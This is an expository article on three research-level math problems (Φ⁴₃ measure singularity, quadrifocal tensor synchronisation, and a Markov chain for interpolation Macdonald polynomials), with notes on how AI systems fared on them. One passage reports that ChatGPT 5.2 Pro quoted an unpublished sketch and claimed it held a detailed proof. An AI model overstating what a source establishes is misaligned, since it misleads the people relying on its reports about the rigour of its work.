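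The random shift explains why dimension 2 differs from dimension 3. To a first approximation, the Φ⁴ field is a free field X minus a correction Y, where Y solves the linear equation with the renormalised cube of X in place of the noise. In dimension d, averages of X over a ball of radius r are typically of size r^(1−d/2), so X has regularity 1 − d/2. Cubing triples this number and solving the equation adds 2, so Y has regularity 5 − 3d/2. By the Cameron–Martin theorem, shifting the free field by a fixed function of regularity above 1 doesn't change which events have probability zero. Y is this regular when d is less than 8/3, which includes dimension 2, where its regularity is 2, but not dimension 3, where it is only 1/2.

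### Why dimension 3 is also the borderline for shifts

A measure can be singular to the free field and still be equivalent to its own smooth shifts. If dimension could take any value, this would be true of μ in a range above 8/3. Hairer and Peroni explain that this range ends at exactly 3, the dimension in Question 1.

A heuristic calculation with the formal density shows where the number 3 comes from. Dividing the density of the shifted measure by that of μ gives exp(−D), where D contains the terms

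½∫ψ²(3Φ² − C) − ∫ψ(Φ³ − CΦ)

and others that are harmless for smooth ψ. Since C = 3c₁ − 9c₂, the first integral splits into a multiple of ∫ψ²(Φ² − c₁), which converges, and (9/2)c₂∫ψ². If ∫ψ(Φ³ − CΦ) is also well behaved, D tends to infinity along with c₂. The density then tends to zero, which suggests that the two measures are mutually singular.

The answer therefore depends on whether c₂ is infinite. It is a sum over pairs of wave vectors k and l of terms of size about 1/(|k|²|l|²(|k|² + |l|²)). In dimension 3, the sum of 1/|k|² over all k shorter than l is about |l|. This leaves a sum of 1/|l|³ over l, which grows like log N. In dimension d the same calculation gives N^(2d−6), so c₂ stays bounded for d < 3 and first diverges at d = 3.

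The heuristic gives the right answer, but Hairer and Peroni point out two flaws in it. One is that Φ³ − CΦ does not converge to a random distribution. In dimension 3, the covariance of the free field at two points a distance r apart is about 1/r, so the covariance of the renormalised cube is about 1/r³. Integrating this over space down to distance 1/N gives log N, so the variance of ∫ψ(Φ³ − CΦ) grows without limit. The heuristic therefore ignores a random term of size √(log N).

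The other flaw is that even if the density at cutoff N diverges as N grows, the limiting measures need not be singular. On the interval [0, 1], take the probability density proportional to exp(−n cos(nx)). Its maximum is e²ⁿ times its minimum, and its logarithm does not converge as n grows. But the peaks are only 2π/n apart, and they all carry the same probability. The probability of any fixed interval therefore approaches the interval's length, so the measures converge to Lebesgue measure, the uniform distribution.

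### The proof by Hairer and Peroni

The released proof avoids densities altogether. It constructs an event B that has probability one under μ and probability zero under the shifted measure. The event uses the quantity that causes the first flaw. For a field u, let u_N be its part with |k| ≤ N, and define

Q_N(u) = ∫ψ(u_N³ − Cu_N), with C = 3c₁ − 9c₂.

B is the event that Q_N(u)/(log N)^γ tends to zero as N runs through the powers of 2, where γ is a fixed number between 1/2 and 1.

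To show that B has probability one under μ, the proof represents the field as the equilibrium of the Parisi–Wu equation. By earlier work on that equation, the field has the form

u = X − Y + v,

where X and Y are the free field and the correction from before, and v has regularity just below 1. Substituting this into the cube gives

u_N³ − 3c₁u_N = (X_N³ − 3c₁X_N) + 3(X_N² − c₁)(v_N − Y_N) + other terms.

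The other terms vanish once we divide by (log N)^γ. The renormalised cube of X has size √(log N), as the calculation with 1/r³ showed, so it vanishes too. Only the product in the middle remains, and it diverges because its factors are too rough to multiply.

This divergence has a simple form. Y comes from a product of three copies of X, and two of them can pair up with the two copies in X_N² − c₁. This leaves one copy of X and can happen in three ways, so (X_N² − c₁)Y_N equals 3c₂X_N plus something that converges. For v, the proof uses the fact that its roughest part is about −3(v − Y)Z, where Z solves the linear equation with X² − c₁ in place of the noise. The mean of (X_N² − c₁)Z_N is the constant c₂, so (X_N² − c₁)v_N equals −3c₂(v_N − Y_N) plus something that converges. Taking the difference gives

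(X_N² − c₁)(v_N − Y_N) = −3c₂(X_N − Y_N + v_N) + a convergent term.

The bracket on the right is u_N. Three times the product is therefore −9c₂u_N up to a convergent term, and the 9c₂u_N in the definition of Q_N cancels it. So Q_N has size at most about √(log N), and Q_N divided by (log N)^γ tends to zero.

Getting from typical sizes to a statement that holds with probability one takes one more step. After division, the variance of the renormalised cube is about (log N)^(1−2γ), which decreases so slowly that its sum over the powers of 2 is infinite. For polynomials in normal variables, however, the variance also bounds all higher moments. The sum of a high enough moment is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many large deviations occur, with probability one.

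Now add ψ to the field. Expanding the cube gives

Q_N(u + ψ) − Q_N(u) = ∫ψ(3ψ_N(u_N² − c₁) + 3ψ_N²u_N + ψ_N³ + 9c₂ψ_N).

The first three terms converge, so they disappear after division by (log N)^γ. The last one is 9c₂ times ∫ψψ_N, which approaches ∫ψ², a positive number. Since c₂ grows at least as fast as log N, this term still tends to infinity after division. The shifted field is therefore almost never in B, and the two measures are mutually singular. (In the printed estimate for c₂, an inner integral runs to infinity instead of stopping at N, but this changes the result only by a bounded amount.)

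The two sizes separate very slowly. Ignoring constants, for log N = 10,000 the random part of Q_N has size 100 and the shift adds 10,000. With γ = 3/4, dividing by 1,000 gives 0.1 and 10. N would have more than 4,300 digits, so no simulation could show the effect at this scale.

The same event also separates μ from the free field. For a free field X, nothing cancels the term 9c₂X_N in Q_N, so Q_N diverges even after division. If the interaction strength is zero, μ is a free field and is equivalent to each of its smooth shifts. Hairer and Peroni's theorem covers every nonzero strength and every choice of the particles' mass.

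### The planned paper

The released solution is a simplified version of a result from Hairer and Peroni's paper "Quasi shift invariance of Φ⁴ measures", which does not appear to be out as of early December 2026. A measure is quasi-invariant under a shift if it is equivalent to the shifted measure. The paper's title refers to Φ⁴ measures in general, and the answer to Question 1 settles the borderline case, where power counting alone does not determine whether quasi-invariance holds.

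The answer is also relevant to another way of constructing the Parisi–Wu evolution, the theory of Dirichlet forms, which derives a random evolution from the measure using derivatives in smooth directions. For more than 25 years, mathematicians had been unable to show that the required form is well defined for Φ⁴₃. One obstacle was that the measure might not be quasi-invariant in smooth directions, and Hairer and Peroni have now shown that it is not.

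### A sketch on Hairer's homepage

The sketch of the proof on Hairer's homepage was a short note he had posted some years earlier. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he overlooked it when he chose the problem, but the Wayback Machine had archived it and people found it soon after the questions came out.

ChatGPT 5.2 Pro also found the note. In the organisers' test, it answered by quoting the note and claiming that it contained a detailed proof. Hairer rejected this answer because mathematicians do not accept a result on the basis of a rough sketch in an unpublished note, and the prompt had specified the standards of the mathematical literature. Scientific American reported that the systems had the sketch but failed to fill in the gaps.

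The note revealed much of the proof, as an outside attempt shows. Wolz and Althöfer (2026), in *Rigorous Proof of Mutual Singularity for the Φ⁴₃ Measure*, dated 9 February, cite the note under the title "Φ⁴₃ is orthogonal to GFF" (GFF is the Gaussian free field). They take from it the statement that a renormalised cube, divided by the logarithm to the power 3/4, tends to zero under μ. This is essentially the harder half of Hairer and Peroni's proof. Working out the effect of the shift then takes only about a page of algebra. Their answer is right, but they treat a statement that the note only sketches as an established theorem.

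The contamination makes Question 1 a weaker test of reasoning than the organisers intended. A model that found the note would still have had to prove that the 9c₂ terms cancel, but would not have had to invent the event. A correct proof from a system with web access would therefore have been hard to interpret.

### Starting from a false premise

Other answers in the organisers' test assumed that μ is equivalent to the free-field measure, which is true only in dimension 2. The free-field measure is equivalent to its smooth shifts, so any measure equivalent to it has the same property. This deduction is valid, but in dimension 3 the false premise leads to the wrong answer.

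*A First Proof Sprint* makes a similar mistake and answers yes with "medium-high" confidence. It writes μ as a density times the free-field measure, even though the formula contains a constant that diverges when one removes the cutoff, and combines this with the Cameron–Martin theorem. For the density it cites work by Barashkov and Gubinelli, whose later paper proves that μ has no density with respect to the free field, only with respect to a free field with a random shift. Feng and colleagues report that neither version of Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia returned a solution.

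## Question 9, Joe Kileel: algebraic relations between views from several cameras

To reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs, a program has to work out where the cameras were. It can use arrays of numbers estimated from four photographs at a time, but each array comes with an unknown scale factor. Question 9 is whether one can use polynomial equations to check whether these factors are consistent without knowing the cameras. Kileel, Daniel Miao and Gilad Lerman proved that one can. The equations hold exactly when four large matrices have rank at most 4.

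### Cameras as matrices

Structure from motion is the process of recovering a scene and the camera positions from photographs. A program matches distinctive points between images and estimates how small groups of cameras are placed relative to one another. It then combines these estimates into one arrangement of all the cameras, a step called synchronisation. Incremental methods add one camera at a time, so errors can build up, while global methods place all the cameras at once.

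A 3 × 4 matrix P describes a simple camera. To find where the point (X, Y, Z) appears in the image, we multiply P by the column (X, Y, Z, 1), which gives three numbers a, b and c. The image point is (a/c, b/c). For example, if P is the 3 × 3 identity matrix followed by a column of zeros, the camera is at the origin and looks along the Z axis. The point (2, 4, 2) then appears at (1, 2). Multiplying P by a nonzero number multiplies a, b and c by that number and leaves the image unchanged, so photographs can determine P only up to a factor.

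### Two, three and four views

A point in one photograph could be the image of any point along a ray in space. In a second photograph this ray appears as a line, and the matching point must lie on it. The 3 × 3 fundamental matrix F expresses this condition as xᵀFy = 0, where x and y are the matching image points, each with a 1 added as third coordinate. If the second camera is the camera above moved sideways along the X axis, the condition is x₂ − y₂ = 0, so matching points have the same height. Multiplying F by 10 gives 10x₂ − 10y₂ = 0, which is the same condition, so matching points cannot determine the scale of F.

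The trifocal tensor relates three views and has 3 × 3 × 3 entries. The quadrifocal tensor relates four views and has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 entries. Its (i, j, k, l) entry is the determinant of the 4 × 4 matrix whose rows are row i of the first camera matrix, row j of the second, row k of the third and row l of the fourth.

A line drawn in an image corresponds to a plane in space through the camera's centre, and a combination of the camera's rows gives that plane's equation. If we draw a line through the image of the same point in each of four photographs, the four planes meet at that point, so this determinant, formed from their equations, is zero. This gives a linear equation in the 81 entries with zero on the right, which again leaves their scale unknown. *The Quadrifocal Variety* (2015) notes that the series of tensors ends at four views.

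The four cameras need not be different, and *QuadSync* (Miao, Lerman and Kileel, 2026) lists what happens when some are the same. If two are the same, the entries come from a trifocal tensor. If the cameras form two equal pairs, the entries come from a fundamental matrix. If three are the same, the entries give where one camera would appear in another's image. If all four are the same, every entry is zero, because the determinant uses four rows and a camera has only three, so one must repeat.

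### What the polynomials have to detect

With n cameras there are n⁴ − n tensors that are not zero, or 620 for n = 5. Each estimated tensor is the true one multiplied by an unknown factor λ(α, β, γ, δ), where the Greek letters number the cameras. Question 9 calls for polynomials that vanish exactly when these factors have the form

λ(α, β, γ, δ) = u(α) v(β) w(γ) x(δ)

for four lists u, v, w and x of nonzero numbers. The polynomials must not depend on the cameras, and their degrees must not grow with n.

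Factors of this form are harmless. If u, v, w and x are the same list, the factors only rescale the camera matrices, which does not change the images. *QuadSync* gives the same factor to tensors that differ only in the order of their cameras, because the tensors' entries agree up to sign and order. The four lists must then be proportional, so the factors can only rescale the cameras and multiply all the tensors by one constant.

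A test of the scales has to combine entries from different tensors. *The Quadrifocal Variety* describes 600 polynomials of degree 3 that vanish on every quadrifocal tensor, but each polynomial involves only one tensor and also vanishes on every multiple of that tensor.

### The three-view result

The question extends earlier work on arrays with unknown scales. In cryo-electron microscopy, biologists reconstruct a molecule from images taken in unknown directions. The Fourier transforms of any two images agree along a line, and a vector along that line has an arbitrary length. In *Algebraic Constraints and Algorithms for Common Lines in Cryo-EM* (2024), Muller, Duncan, Kileel and colleagues put the vectors from n images into a 2n × n matrix. With the right lengths the matrix has rank 3, and they proved that these lengths are essentially unique.

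Miao, Lerman and Kileel (2024) applied the same idea to cameras in *Tensor-Based Synchronization and the Low-Rankness of the Block Trifocal Tensor*. They stacked all the trifocal tensors of n cameras into one tensor with three indices, each running from 1 to 3n. With the right scales, its multilinear rank, the list of the ranks of its three flattenings, is (6, 4, 4) however many cameras there are. By Theorem 2 of the paper, the three-view version of Question 9, a rescaling that preserves these ranks must factor into three lists of numbers, one for each index.

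Their synchronisation method starts from an incomplete set of estimated trifocal tensors. It uses singular vectors of the flattenings to bring the stacked tensor close to the required ranks and recover the scales. It then computes all the cameras together.

Four views have an advantage when the cameras lie on a line, as they often do on a moving car or robot. The rank of the trifocal tensor's first flattening then drops from 6 to 5, and the rank of the corresponding matrix of fundamental matrices drops from 6 to 4. Methods that rely on these ranks need extra steps, such as adding virtual cameras. The four-view ranks do not change unless all the cameras have the same centre.

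### Why the rank is at most 4

The released solution, printed by Abouzaid and colleagues, stacks all the quadrifocal tensors into one tensor in the same way. Each of its four indices selects a row of some camera. Let A be the 3n × 4 matrix made of all the cameras on top of one another. The usual formula for a determinant gives the entry with indices p, q, r and s as

sum over a, b, c, d of C(a, b, c, d) A(p, a) A(q, b) A(r, c) A(s, d).

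Here a, b, c and d run from 1 to 4. C is 1 if (a, b, c, d) is an even permutation of (1, 2, 3, 4), −1 if it is an odd permutation, and 0 otherwise.

This is a Tucker decomposition, which writes a large tensor as a small core tensor multiplied by a matrix along each index. The core C has only 24 nonzero entries, and the matrix is A each time. (The CP decomposition in Question 10 is the special case in which the core is zero off its main diagonal.)

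The formula shows that every row of a flattening is a combination of the same four rows, so any five rows are linearly dependent and every 5 × 5 minor (the determinant of five chosen rows and columns) is zero. These minors are the polynomials that answer Question 9. They have degree 5 for every n and do not depend on the cameras. For five cameras there are already more than 10¹⁹ of them, so in practice one would compute the ranks of the flattenings instead.

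Rescaling by u(α)v(β)w(γ)x(δ) multiplies the rows and columns of a flattening by nonzero numbers, which does not change its rank, so the minors remain zero. Showing that no other rescaling keeps them zero is harder.

### The normal form 1, c, c², c³

The proof first divides λ by a product of four lists, chosen so that λ becomes 1 whenever exactly one of the four indices differs from 1. It then uses minors with all three rows of camera 1 and two rows of another camera.

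A small example shows how such a minor constrains the factors. Let camera 1 have the rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and let camera 2 have the rows (0, 0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Write p for λ(2, 2, 1, 1) and q for λ(2, 1, 2, 1). With the columns chosen in the released solution, the rows of the first minor are

(−1, 0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), (0, −q, 0, 0, 0) and (−p, 0, q, q, 0).

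If p = q = 1, the last row is the sum of the first and third, so the determinant is zero, as it should be. In general the determinant is q(q − p). Since q is not zero, the minor vanishes only if p = q.

Similar minors show that all factors with exactly two indices different from 1 have the same value c. The proof then replaces one column so that the determinant involves a factor λ with three such indices. This determinant is a multiple of c(c² − λ), so λ must be c². When λ is instead a factor with four such indices, the determinant is a multiple of c(c³ − λ), so λ must be c³.

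These values factor as required if u = v = w = (1, c, …, c) and x = (1/c, 1, …, 1).

| Indices different from 1 | Example | u · v · w · x | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | λ(2, 1, 1, 1) | c · 1 · 1 · 1/c | 1 |
| Two | λ(2, 3, 1, 1) | c · c · 1 · 1/c | c |
| Three | λ(2, 3, 4, 1) | c · c · c · 1/c | c² |
| Four | λ(2, 3, 4, 5) | c · c · c · 1 | c³ |

For λ(1, 1, 1, 1) the product is 1/c, but this does not matter because the corresponding tensor is zero. The indices in the proof can also be equal, so the assumption of at least five cameras seems stronger than necessary.

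(The released solution has a slip in the first step. It calls the last two rows of the minor "linearly independent" when q = 0, but they are dependent, which is why q divides the determinant. *QuadSync* repeats the slip.)

### Why one example is enough

For other cameras, the determinant in the first step is s·q(q − p), where s is a polynomial in the entries of the camera matrices. The argument fails if s is zero, as it is for some special cameras. Question 9 excludes these by requiring the cameras to be Zariski-generic. Muller and colleagues explain that a property holds generically if it holds everywhere outside some set defined by polynomial equations. Such a set is thin, like a curve in the plane, so a randomly chosen point lies outside it with probability 1.

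A polynomial that is nonzero at one point is not the zero polynomial, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. One example with s ≠ 0 therefore proves that s ≠ 0 for generic cameras. The released solution uses random numbers on a computer to find such an example for each of its three steps. For the first step, the pair of cameras above also works, since it gives s = 1. A random example gives a rigorous proof as long as the computation is reliable, because it only has to show that a number is not zero.

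### An AI proof with a torus action

Kileel judged the best answer in the organisers' test "essentially correct". It used the same 5 × 5 minors but proved their property differently. The columns of a flattening span a 4-dimensional space V, which is a point of the Grassmannian, the space of all 4-dimensional subspaces. Rescaling each camera's three coordinates by its own nonzero number t(α) can move V to another point of the Grassmannian, and these rescalings form a group called a torus. The AI proof includes an argument that, for a generic V, only rescalings with all t(α) equal leave V in place.

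Kileel only outlines the argument, but this claim has a short proof for the spaces V that come from cameras. If a rescaling maps V to itself, there is a 4 × 4 matrix M with t(α)P = PM for every camera α, where P is that camera's matrix. So P sends every column of M − t(α)I to zero. Since P has rank 3, it sends only the multiples of one vector to zero, so M − t(α)I has rank at most 1. The difference of two such matrices, (t(α) − t(β))I, has rank at most 2. Since I has rank 4, t(α) = t(β).

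To apply this to λ, we fix β, γ and δ, not all equal. For generic cameras, the columns with these indices span V. After rescaling, they span V rescaled by the numbers λ(α, β, γ, δ). If the whole flattening still has rank 4, every choice of β, γ and δ must give the same space, so the lists of factors for different choices are proportional. This separates α from the other three indices, and the other flattenings separate the rest. The cases with three equal indices need extra care, which may be why Kileel found this part of the AI proof "somewhat fidgety".

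The torus argument explains why the scales are rigid and needs no numerical check. Kileel's proof is more direct because it identifies the minors that force each factor to have the right value.

Some other runs in the organisers' test produced the claim that no suitable polynomials exist. Kileel thought this came from confusion about the setup that arose midway. *A First Proof Sprint* recognised the quadrifocal tensors and answered yes, but used a different rank condition. If we fix two of the four rows in the determinant, the entries form a rank 2 matrix indexed by the other two rows, which gives relations of degree 3 instead of 5. *QuadSync* also proves a version of this rank condition.

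### How much the 2024 paper gave away

Kileel noted that a model that found and understood the 2024 paper would have a "warm-start". The paper stacks the tensors, uses multilinear rank and proves a theorem of the same form. Someone who knows the paper could guess the 5 × 5 minors quickly, and the four-view decomposition is just the formula for a determinant. They would still have to prove that the minors detect every inconsistent rescaling.

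The best answer came from the prompt that discouraged web search. This doesn't rule out help from the paper, which had been public long enough that it could have been in the model's training data. But the question never mentions cameras, so to use the paper the model would have had to recognise the connection, and the torus argument differs from the minor-by-minor method. The success is therefore better evidence that the model can find a proof than that it can invent the relations.

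### Publication and use

The four-view theorem appeared in *QuadSync*, a preprint from February 2026 that CVPR, a computer vision conference, later accepted. The proof there matches the released solution almost word for word. *QuadSync* also turns the theorem into an algorithm, which alternately adjusts the scales and the cameras until the stacked tensor fits the Tucker decomposition. The algorithm sums the errors without squaring them, which limits the influence of bad estimates.

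Miao and colleagues tested this algorithm, and a version that also uses two- and three-view data, on standard collections of photographs. At least one of the two was best or close to best at locating the cameras in 7 of 11 scenes from one collection and 4 of 6 from another. They did well when more than 70 percent of the quadrifocal tensors were available and usually did poorly when less than 30 percent were. In a simulation with cameras on a line and no noise, the algorithm recovered the cameras even with 40 percent of the tensors missing.

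The experiments on photographs do not show how well quadrifocal tensors can be estimated directly from images. Because practical methods for doing so are lacking, the researchers first estimated trifocal tensors, combined the resulting cameras in groups of four, and calculated the quadrifocal tensors from them. The stacked tensor for n cameras has 81n⁴ entries, so doubling the number of cameras makes it 16 times larger. Sampling reduces the computation. For a scene with 13 images, each flattening has 59,319 columns, but using 30 random columns per update gave similar accuracy. For large scenes, the researchers suggest dividing the cameras into groups.

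## Question 3, Lauren Williams: a random process that produces Macdonald polynomials

Question 3 asks for a random process of moving particles whose long-run probabilities come from interpolation Macdonald polynomials, which are defined by the points where they vanish. Williams and Houcine Ben Dali, both at Harvard, constructed one by adding a step to a process known to work for ordinary Macdonald polynomials. The question excludes processes whose rules use the polynomials themselves. In the organisers' test, the best AI answers broke this condition, and many others solved the known problem for ordinary Macdonald polynomials instead.

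### Particles on a ring

A Markov chain moves at random between states, and the probabilities of its next move depend only on its current state. If it can get from every state to every other, it has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities for the states that a step of the chain leaves unchanged. The probability of each state in this distribution equals the fraction of time the chain spends there in the long run.

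The exclusion process dates from around 1970 and models particles that hop along a line or ring of sites, with at most one particle per site. In the version with several species, each particle is labelled with a positive whole number, and each empty site is labelled 0. In *From multiline queues to Macdonald polynomials via the exclusion process* (Corteel, Mandelshtam and Williams, 2018), two neighbouring labels swap at rate t if the larger comes first in clockwise order, and at rate 1 if the smaller does.

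For example, if the labels 2, 1 and 0 are on a ring of three sites, their clockwise order is either 2, 1, 0 or 2, 0, 1, up to rotation. Every swap changes one order into the other. The first order has two neighbouring pairs with the larger label first and one with the smaller label first, so the process leaves it at rate 1 + 2t. It leaves the second order at rate 2 + t. The long-run probabilities of the two orders are therefore in the ratio (2 + t) : (1 + 2t), which is 5 : 4 when t = 1/2.

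### Macdonald polynomials and queues

A polynomial in several variables is symmetric if exchanging the variables does not change it. Ian Macdonald introduced his symmetric polynomials in the late 1980s. There is one polynomial P_λ for each partition λ, a list of whole numbers in descending order, and its coefficients depend on two parameters, q and t. For λ = (2, 0),

P_λ = x₁² + x₂² + [(1 + q)(1 − t)/(1 − qt)] x₁x₂.

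When q = t, the coefficient of x₁x₂ is 1 and P_λ is a Schur polynomial, one of the basic objects of representation theory. When q = 1, as in Question 3, P_λ is (x₁ + x₂)².

Each P_λ is a sum of asymmetric simple exclusion process (ASEP) polynomials F_μ, one for each arrangement μ of the parts of λ. Luigi Cantini, Jan de Gier and Michael Wheeler discovered in 2015 that F_μ/P_λ is the stationary probability of the state μ when q and all the variables are set to 1. At these values, in the example with three sites, F_μ is (2 + t)/(1 + t) for μ = (2, 1, 0) and (1 + 2t)/(1 + t) for μ = (1, 2, 0), which gives the ratio found above.

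Corteel and her co-authors calculate F_μ with multiline queues, which James Martin had used for the exclusion process. A multiline queue is a stack of rows of balls, with μ as the bottom row. Each ball above the bottom row is a customer who needs a service from the row below. A customer takes the service directly underneath if there is one. Otherwise the customer moves to the right, going around the ring if necessary, and skips each available service with probability t.

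For μ = (0, 2) there are two rows with one ball each, and the lower ball is in column 2. If the upper ball is also in column 2, the queue has weight x₂², with one factor of x₂ for each ball. If it is in column 1, the customer accepts the only service with probability 1 − t on each pass. The parameter q counts the extra turns around the ring, so this queue has weight

x₁x₂(1 − t)(1 + qt + q²t² + …) = x₁x₂(1 − t)/(1 − qt).

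The two weights sum to F_μ. For μ = (2, 0), the same method gives x₁² + x₁x₂q(1 − t)/(1 − qt), and the two polynomials add up to the P_λ above.

### A different speed at each site

The exclusion process uses these polynomials only with all the variables equal. Ayyer, Martin and Williams (2024), in *The inhomogeneous t-PushTASEP and Macdonald polynomials at q=1*, found a process for general x₁, …, xₙ, called the t-PushTASEP. A bell rings at site j at rate 1/xⱼ and sets the particle there moving clockwise. Whenever the particle reaches a vacancy or a particle with a smaller label, it takes that site with probability 1 − t and otherwise moves on. A displaced particle moves by the same rule, and the round ends when a particle takes a vacant site.

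Ayyer and colleagues proved that the stationary probability of μ is F_μ/P_λ at q = 1. For a single species, F_μ is the product of the xⱼ at the occupied sites, so sites with a large xⱼ are occupied more often. Particles tend to stay at these sites because the bells there ring rarely.

Macdonald polynomials had appeared in a Markov chain before. *A probabilistic interpretation of the Macdonald polynomials* (Diaconis and Ram, 2010) describes a chain on partitions whose eigenfunctions, rather than its stationary probabilities, come from the coefficients of these polynomials.

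### Polynomials defined by their zeros

Friedrich Knop and Siddhartha Sahi introduced interpolation Macdonald polynomials around 1996. With one variable, the polynomial of degree k is

(x − 1)(x − q) … (x − qᵏ⁻¹),

which is zero at the first k powers of q. *Macdonald-level extension of beta ensembles and large-N limit transition* (2020) describes the theory in several variables as a far-reaching generalisation of such polynomials, which belong to Newton's method of interpolation.

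With several variables, each partition ν corresponds to a point whose coordinates are products of powers of q and t. The interpolation polynomial P*_λ is zero at the point of every partition ν ≠ λ whose parts add up to no more than the parts of λ. For λ = (1, 0), the only such partition is (0, 0), which corresponds to the point (1/t, 1), and P*_λ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 − 1/t. The terms of highest degree in P*_λ form the ordinary Macdonald polynomial, which is x₁ + x₂ in this example.

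In *A combinatorial formula for Interpolation Macdonald polynomials*, Ben Dali and Williams (2025) split P*_λ into interpolation ASEP polynomials F*_μ and calculated these with signed multiline queues. They added a row of signed balls above each ordinary row. A positive ball in column k has weight xₖ. At q = 1, a negative ball has weight −1/tⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of sites. Some queues have negative weight, so the weights are not probabilities and the formula does not directly describe a random process.

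### The conditions in the question

In Question 3, Williams asks for a Markov chain on the arrangements of λ in which each arrangement μ has stationary probability F*_μ/P*_λ at q = 1. The partition λ must be restricted, meaning that its parts are all different, one is 0 and none is 1. For instance, the parts can be 3, 2 and 0, but not 2, 1 and 0. This condition simplifies the proof, and Ben Dali and Williams later removed it.

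The chain also has to be nontrivial, meaning that its transition probabilities should not be described using the polynomials F*_μ. Without this condition, one could choose each new state at random with the desired probabilities. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is a more refined version of much the same idea. It proposes a random change, such as swapping two particles, and accepts it if the new state should be at least as likely as the old one. Otherwise, it accepts with probability equal to the new state's desired probability divided by the old one's. This method works for any stationary distribution, so it gives no particular insight into Macdonald polynomials.

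The question does not specify which values of t and the xₖ are allowed. Some restriction is needed, because when n = 2, t = 1/2 and x₁ = x₂ = 1.8, the required "probabilities" of the two states are −1/3 and 4/3. The released solution assumes that t is between 0 and 1 and that every xₖ is greater than 1/tⁿ⁻¹.

### The bell, the push and the returning vacancy

Write s for 1/tⁿ⁻¹. Each transition of the chain in the released solution, which Abouzaid and colleagues print in full, has three steps.

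First, a bell rings at one site. It rings at site j with probability proportional to the product of (xₖ − ts) over all sites k before j and (xₖ − s) over all sites k after j.

Second, if there is a particle at site j, it starts a round of displacements by the rules of the t-PushTASEP, which leaves site j vacant. Otherwise, nothing happens.

Third, the vacancy goes from site j to site 1 and travels back clockwise towards j. At each site k on the way, it displaces the particle there with probability

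pₖ = (1 − t)s/(xₖ − ts).

A displaced particle continues towards j in place of the vacancy and can displace others in turn. It uses the same pₖ if the particle it meets is at least as strong as itself. If the particle it meets is weaker, the probability is

qₖ = (1 − t)xₖ/(xₖ − ts).

Whichever particle reaches site j stays there. Unlike in the second step, a weak particle can displace a strong one, and no particle goes around the ring more than once.

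Ben Dali and Williams (2026), in *A probabilistic interpretation for interpolation Macdonald polynomials*, illustrate these steps with eight sites in the state (3, 0, 6, 8, 7, 4, 5, 2). Suppose the bell rings at site 5, which holds the 7. The 7 passes the 4 and displaces the 5, the 5 passes the 2 and displaces the 3, and the 3 moves into the vacancy at site 2. This round produces (5, 3, 6, 8, 0, 4, 7, 2) and has a probability of about 4.5 percent when t = 1/2. The vacancy then goes to site 1 and displaces the 5. The 5 passes the 3 and the 6, then displaces the 8, which settles at site 5. The final state is (0, 3, 6, 5, 8, 4, 7, 2).

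If the xₖ are all very large, pₖ is close to zero and the returning vacancy almost never displaces anything. The bell then rings at site j with probability proportional to 1/xⱼ, so the chain becomes the t-PushTASEP.

### The case of two sites

For n = 2 with labels 2 and 0, the only states are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Here s = 1/t and ts = 1. The bell rings at site 1 with probability (x₂ − 1/t)/D and at site 2 with probability (x₁ − 1)/D, where

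D = x₁ + x₂ − 1 − 1/t.

Suppose the state is (2, 0). If the bell rings at site 1, the particle moves to site 2 and the third step does nothing, so the new state is (0, 2). If it rings at site 2, the second step does nothing. The vacancy then displaces the particle at site 1 with probability p₁ = (1/t − 1)/(x₁ − 1), which also gives (0, 2). The total probability of leaving (2, 0) is therefore

(x₂ − 1/t)/D + (1/t − 1)/D = (x₂ − 1)/D.

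In the state (0, 2), a bell at site 1 changes nothing. A bell at site 2 sends the particle to site 1, where it stays only if the returning vacancy passes it. The vacancy passes with probability 1 − p₁ = (x₁ − 1/t)/(x₁ − 1), so the chain leaves (0, 2) with probability (x₁ − 1/t)/D.

In equilibrium, the chain moves from (2, 0) to (0, 2) as often as it moves back. The stationary probabilities of (2, 0) and (0, 2) are therefore (x₁ − 1/t)/D and (x₂ − 1)/D, which add up to 1. For t = 1/2 and x₁ = x₂ = 3, D is 3. The chain leaves (2, 0) with probability 2/3 and (0, 2) with probability 1/3, so it spends 1/3 of the time in (2, 0) and 2/3 in (0, 2).

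These results agree with the polynomials because, when q = 1, F*_μ equals (x₁ − 1/t)D for μ = (2, 0) and (x₂ − 1)D for μ = (0, 2), and P*_λ equals D².

With only two sites, the chain is the same as the trivial one that picks each new state independently from the stationary distribution. It is nontrivial because its description does not use the polynomials. With three or more sites, the two chains differ. For example, the chain cannot go from (3, 2, 0) to (2, 3, 0) in one step, because the vacancy can end at site 3 only if the bell rings there and the vacancy then passes both particles, which leaves the state unchanged.

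### The proof by signed two-line queues

The proof represents each transition by two pairs of rows in a signed multiline queue. The first pair is an ordinary two-line queue, with the old state η in the top row and κ, the state after the second step, in the bottom row. Ayyer and colleagues had already shown that the weight of this two-line queue is the probability that the second step turns η into κ.

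The other pair is a signed two-line queue, with κ above and the final state ν below. Summing the weights over all possible signs removes the negative terms. If the ball in column k has the same label below it, it can have either sign, and its total weight is xₖ − s. If the label below is larger, the ball must be positive and has weight xₖ. If the label below is smaller, the ball must be negative, but the line joining it to its partner has a second minus sign, so its contribution is positive.

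For each site before j, dividing the weight by xₖ − ts then gives exactly the probability in the third step.

| What happens to the particle at site k | Weight in the queue | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker particle or the vacancy passes it | xₖ − s | 1 − pₖ |
| A stronger particle passes it | t(xₖ − s) | 1 − qₖ |
| A weaker particle or the vacancy displaces it | (1 − t)s | pₖ |
| A stronger particle displaces it | (1 − t)xₖ | qₖ |

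Particles after site j do not move in the third step. Their weights xₖ − s cancel the matching factors in the probability of the bell. The signed queue's weight is therefore E times the probability of the bell and the third step together, where E is the sum of the bell's products over all sites.

The 2025 formula builds F*_ν from these two pairs of rows and a smaller queue above them. Let η⁻ be the state η with every positive label reduced by 1, and let P(η, ν) be the probability that the chain moves from η to ν. The formula becomes

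F*_ν = sum over η of F*_η⁻ · E · P(η, ν).

At q = 1, F*_η equals E times F*_η⁻, so

F*_ν = sum over η of F*_η · P(η, ν).

This means that one step of the chain leaves the distribution unchanged. Since the chain can reach every state from every other, it has no other stationary distribution.

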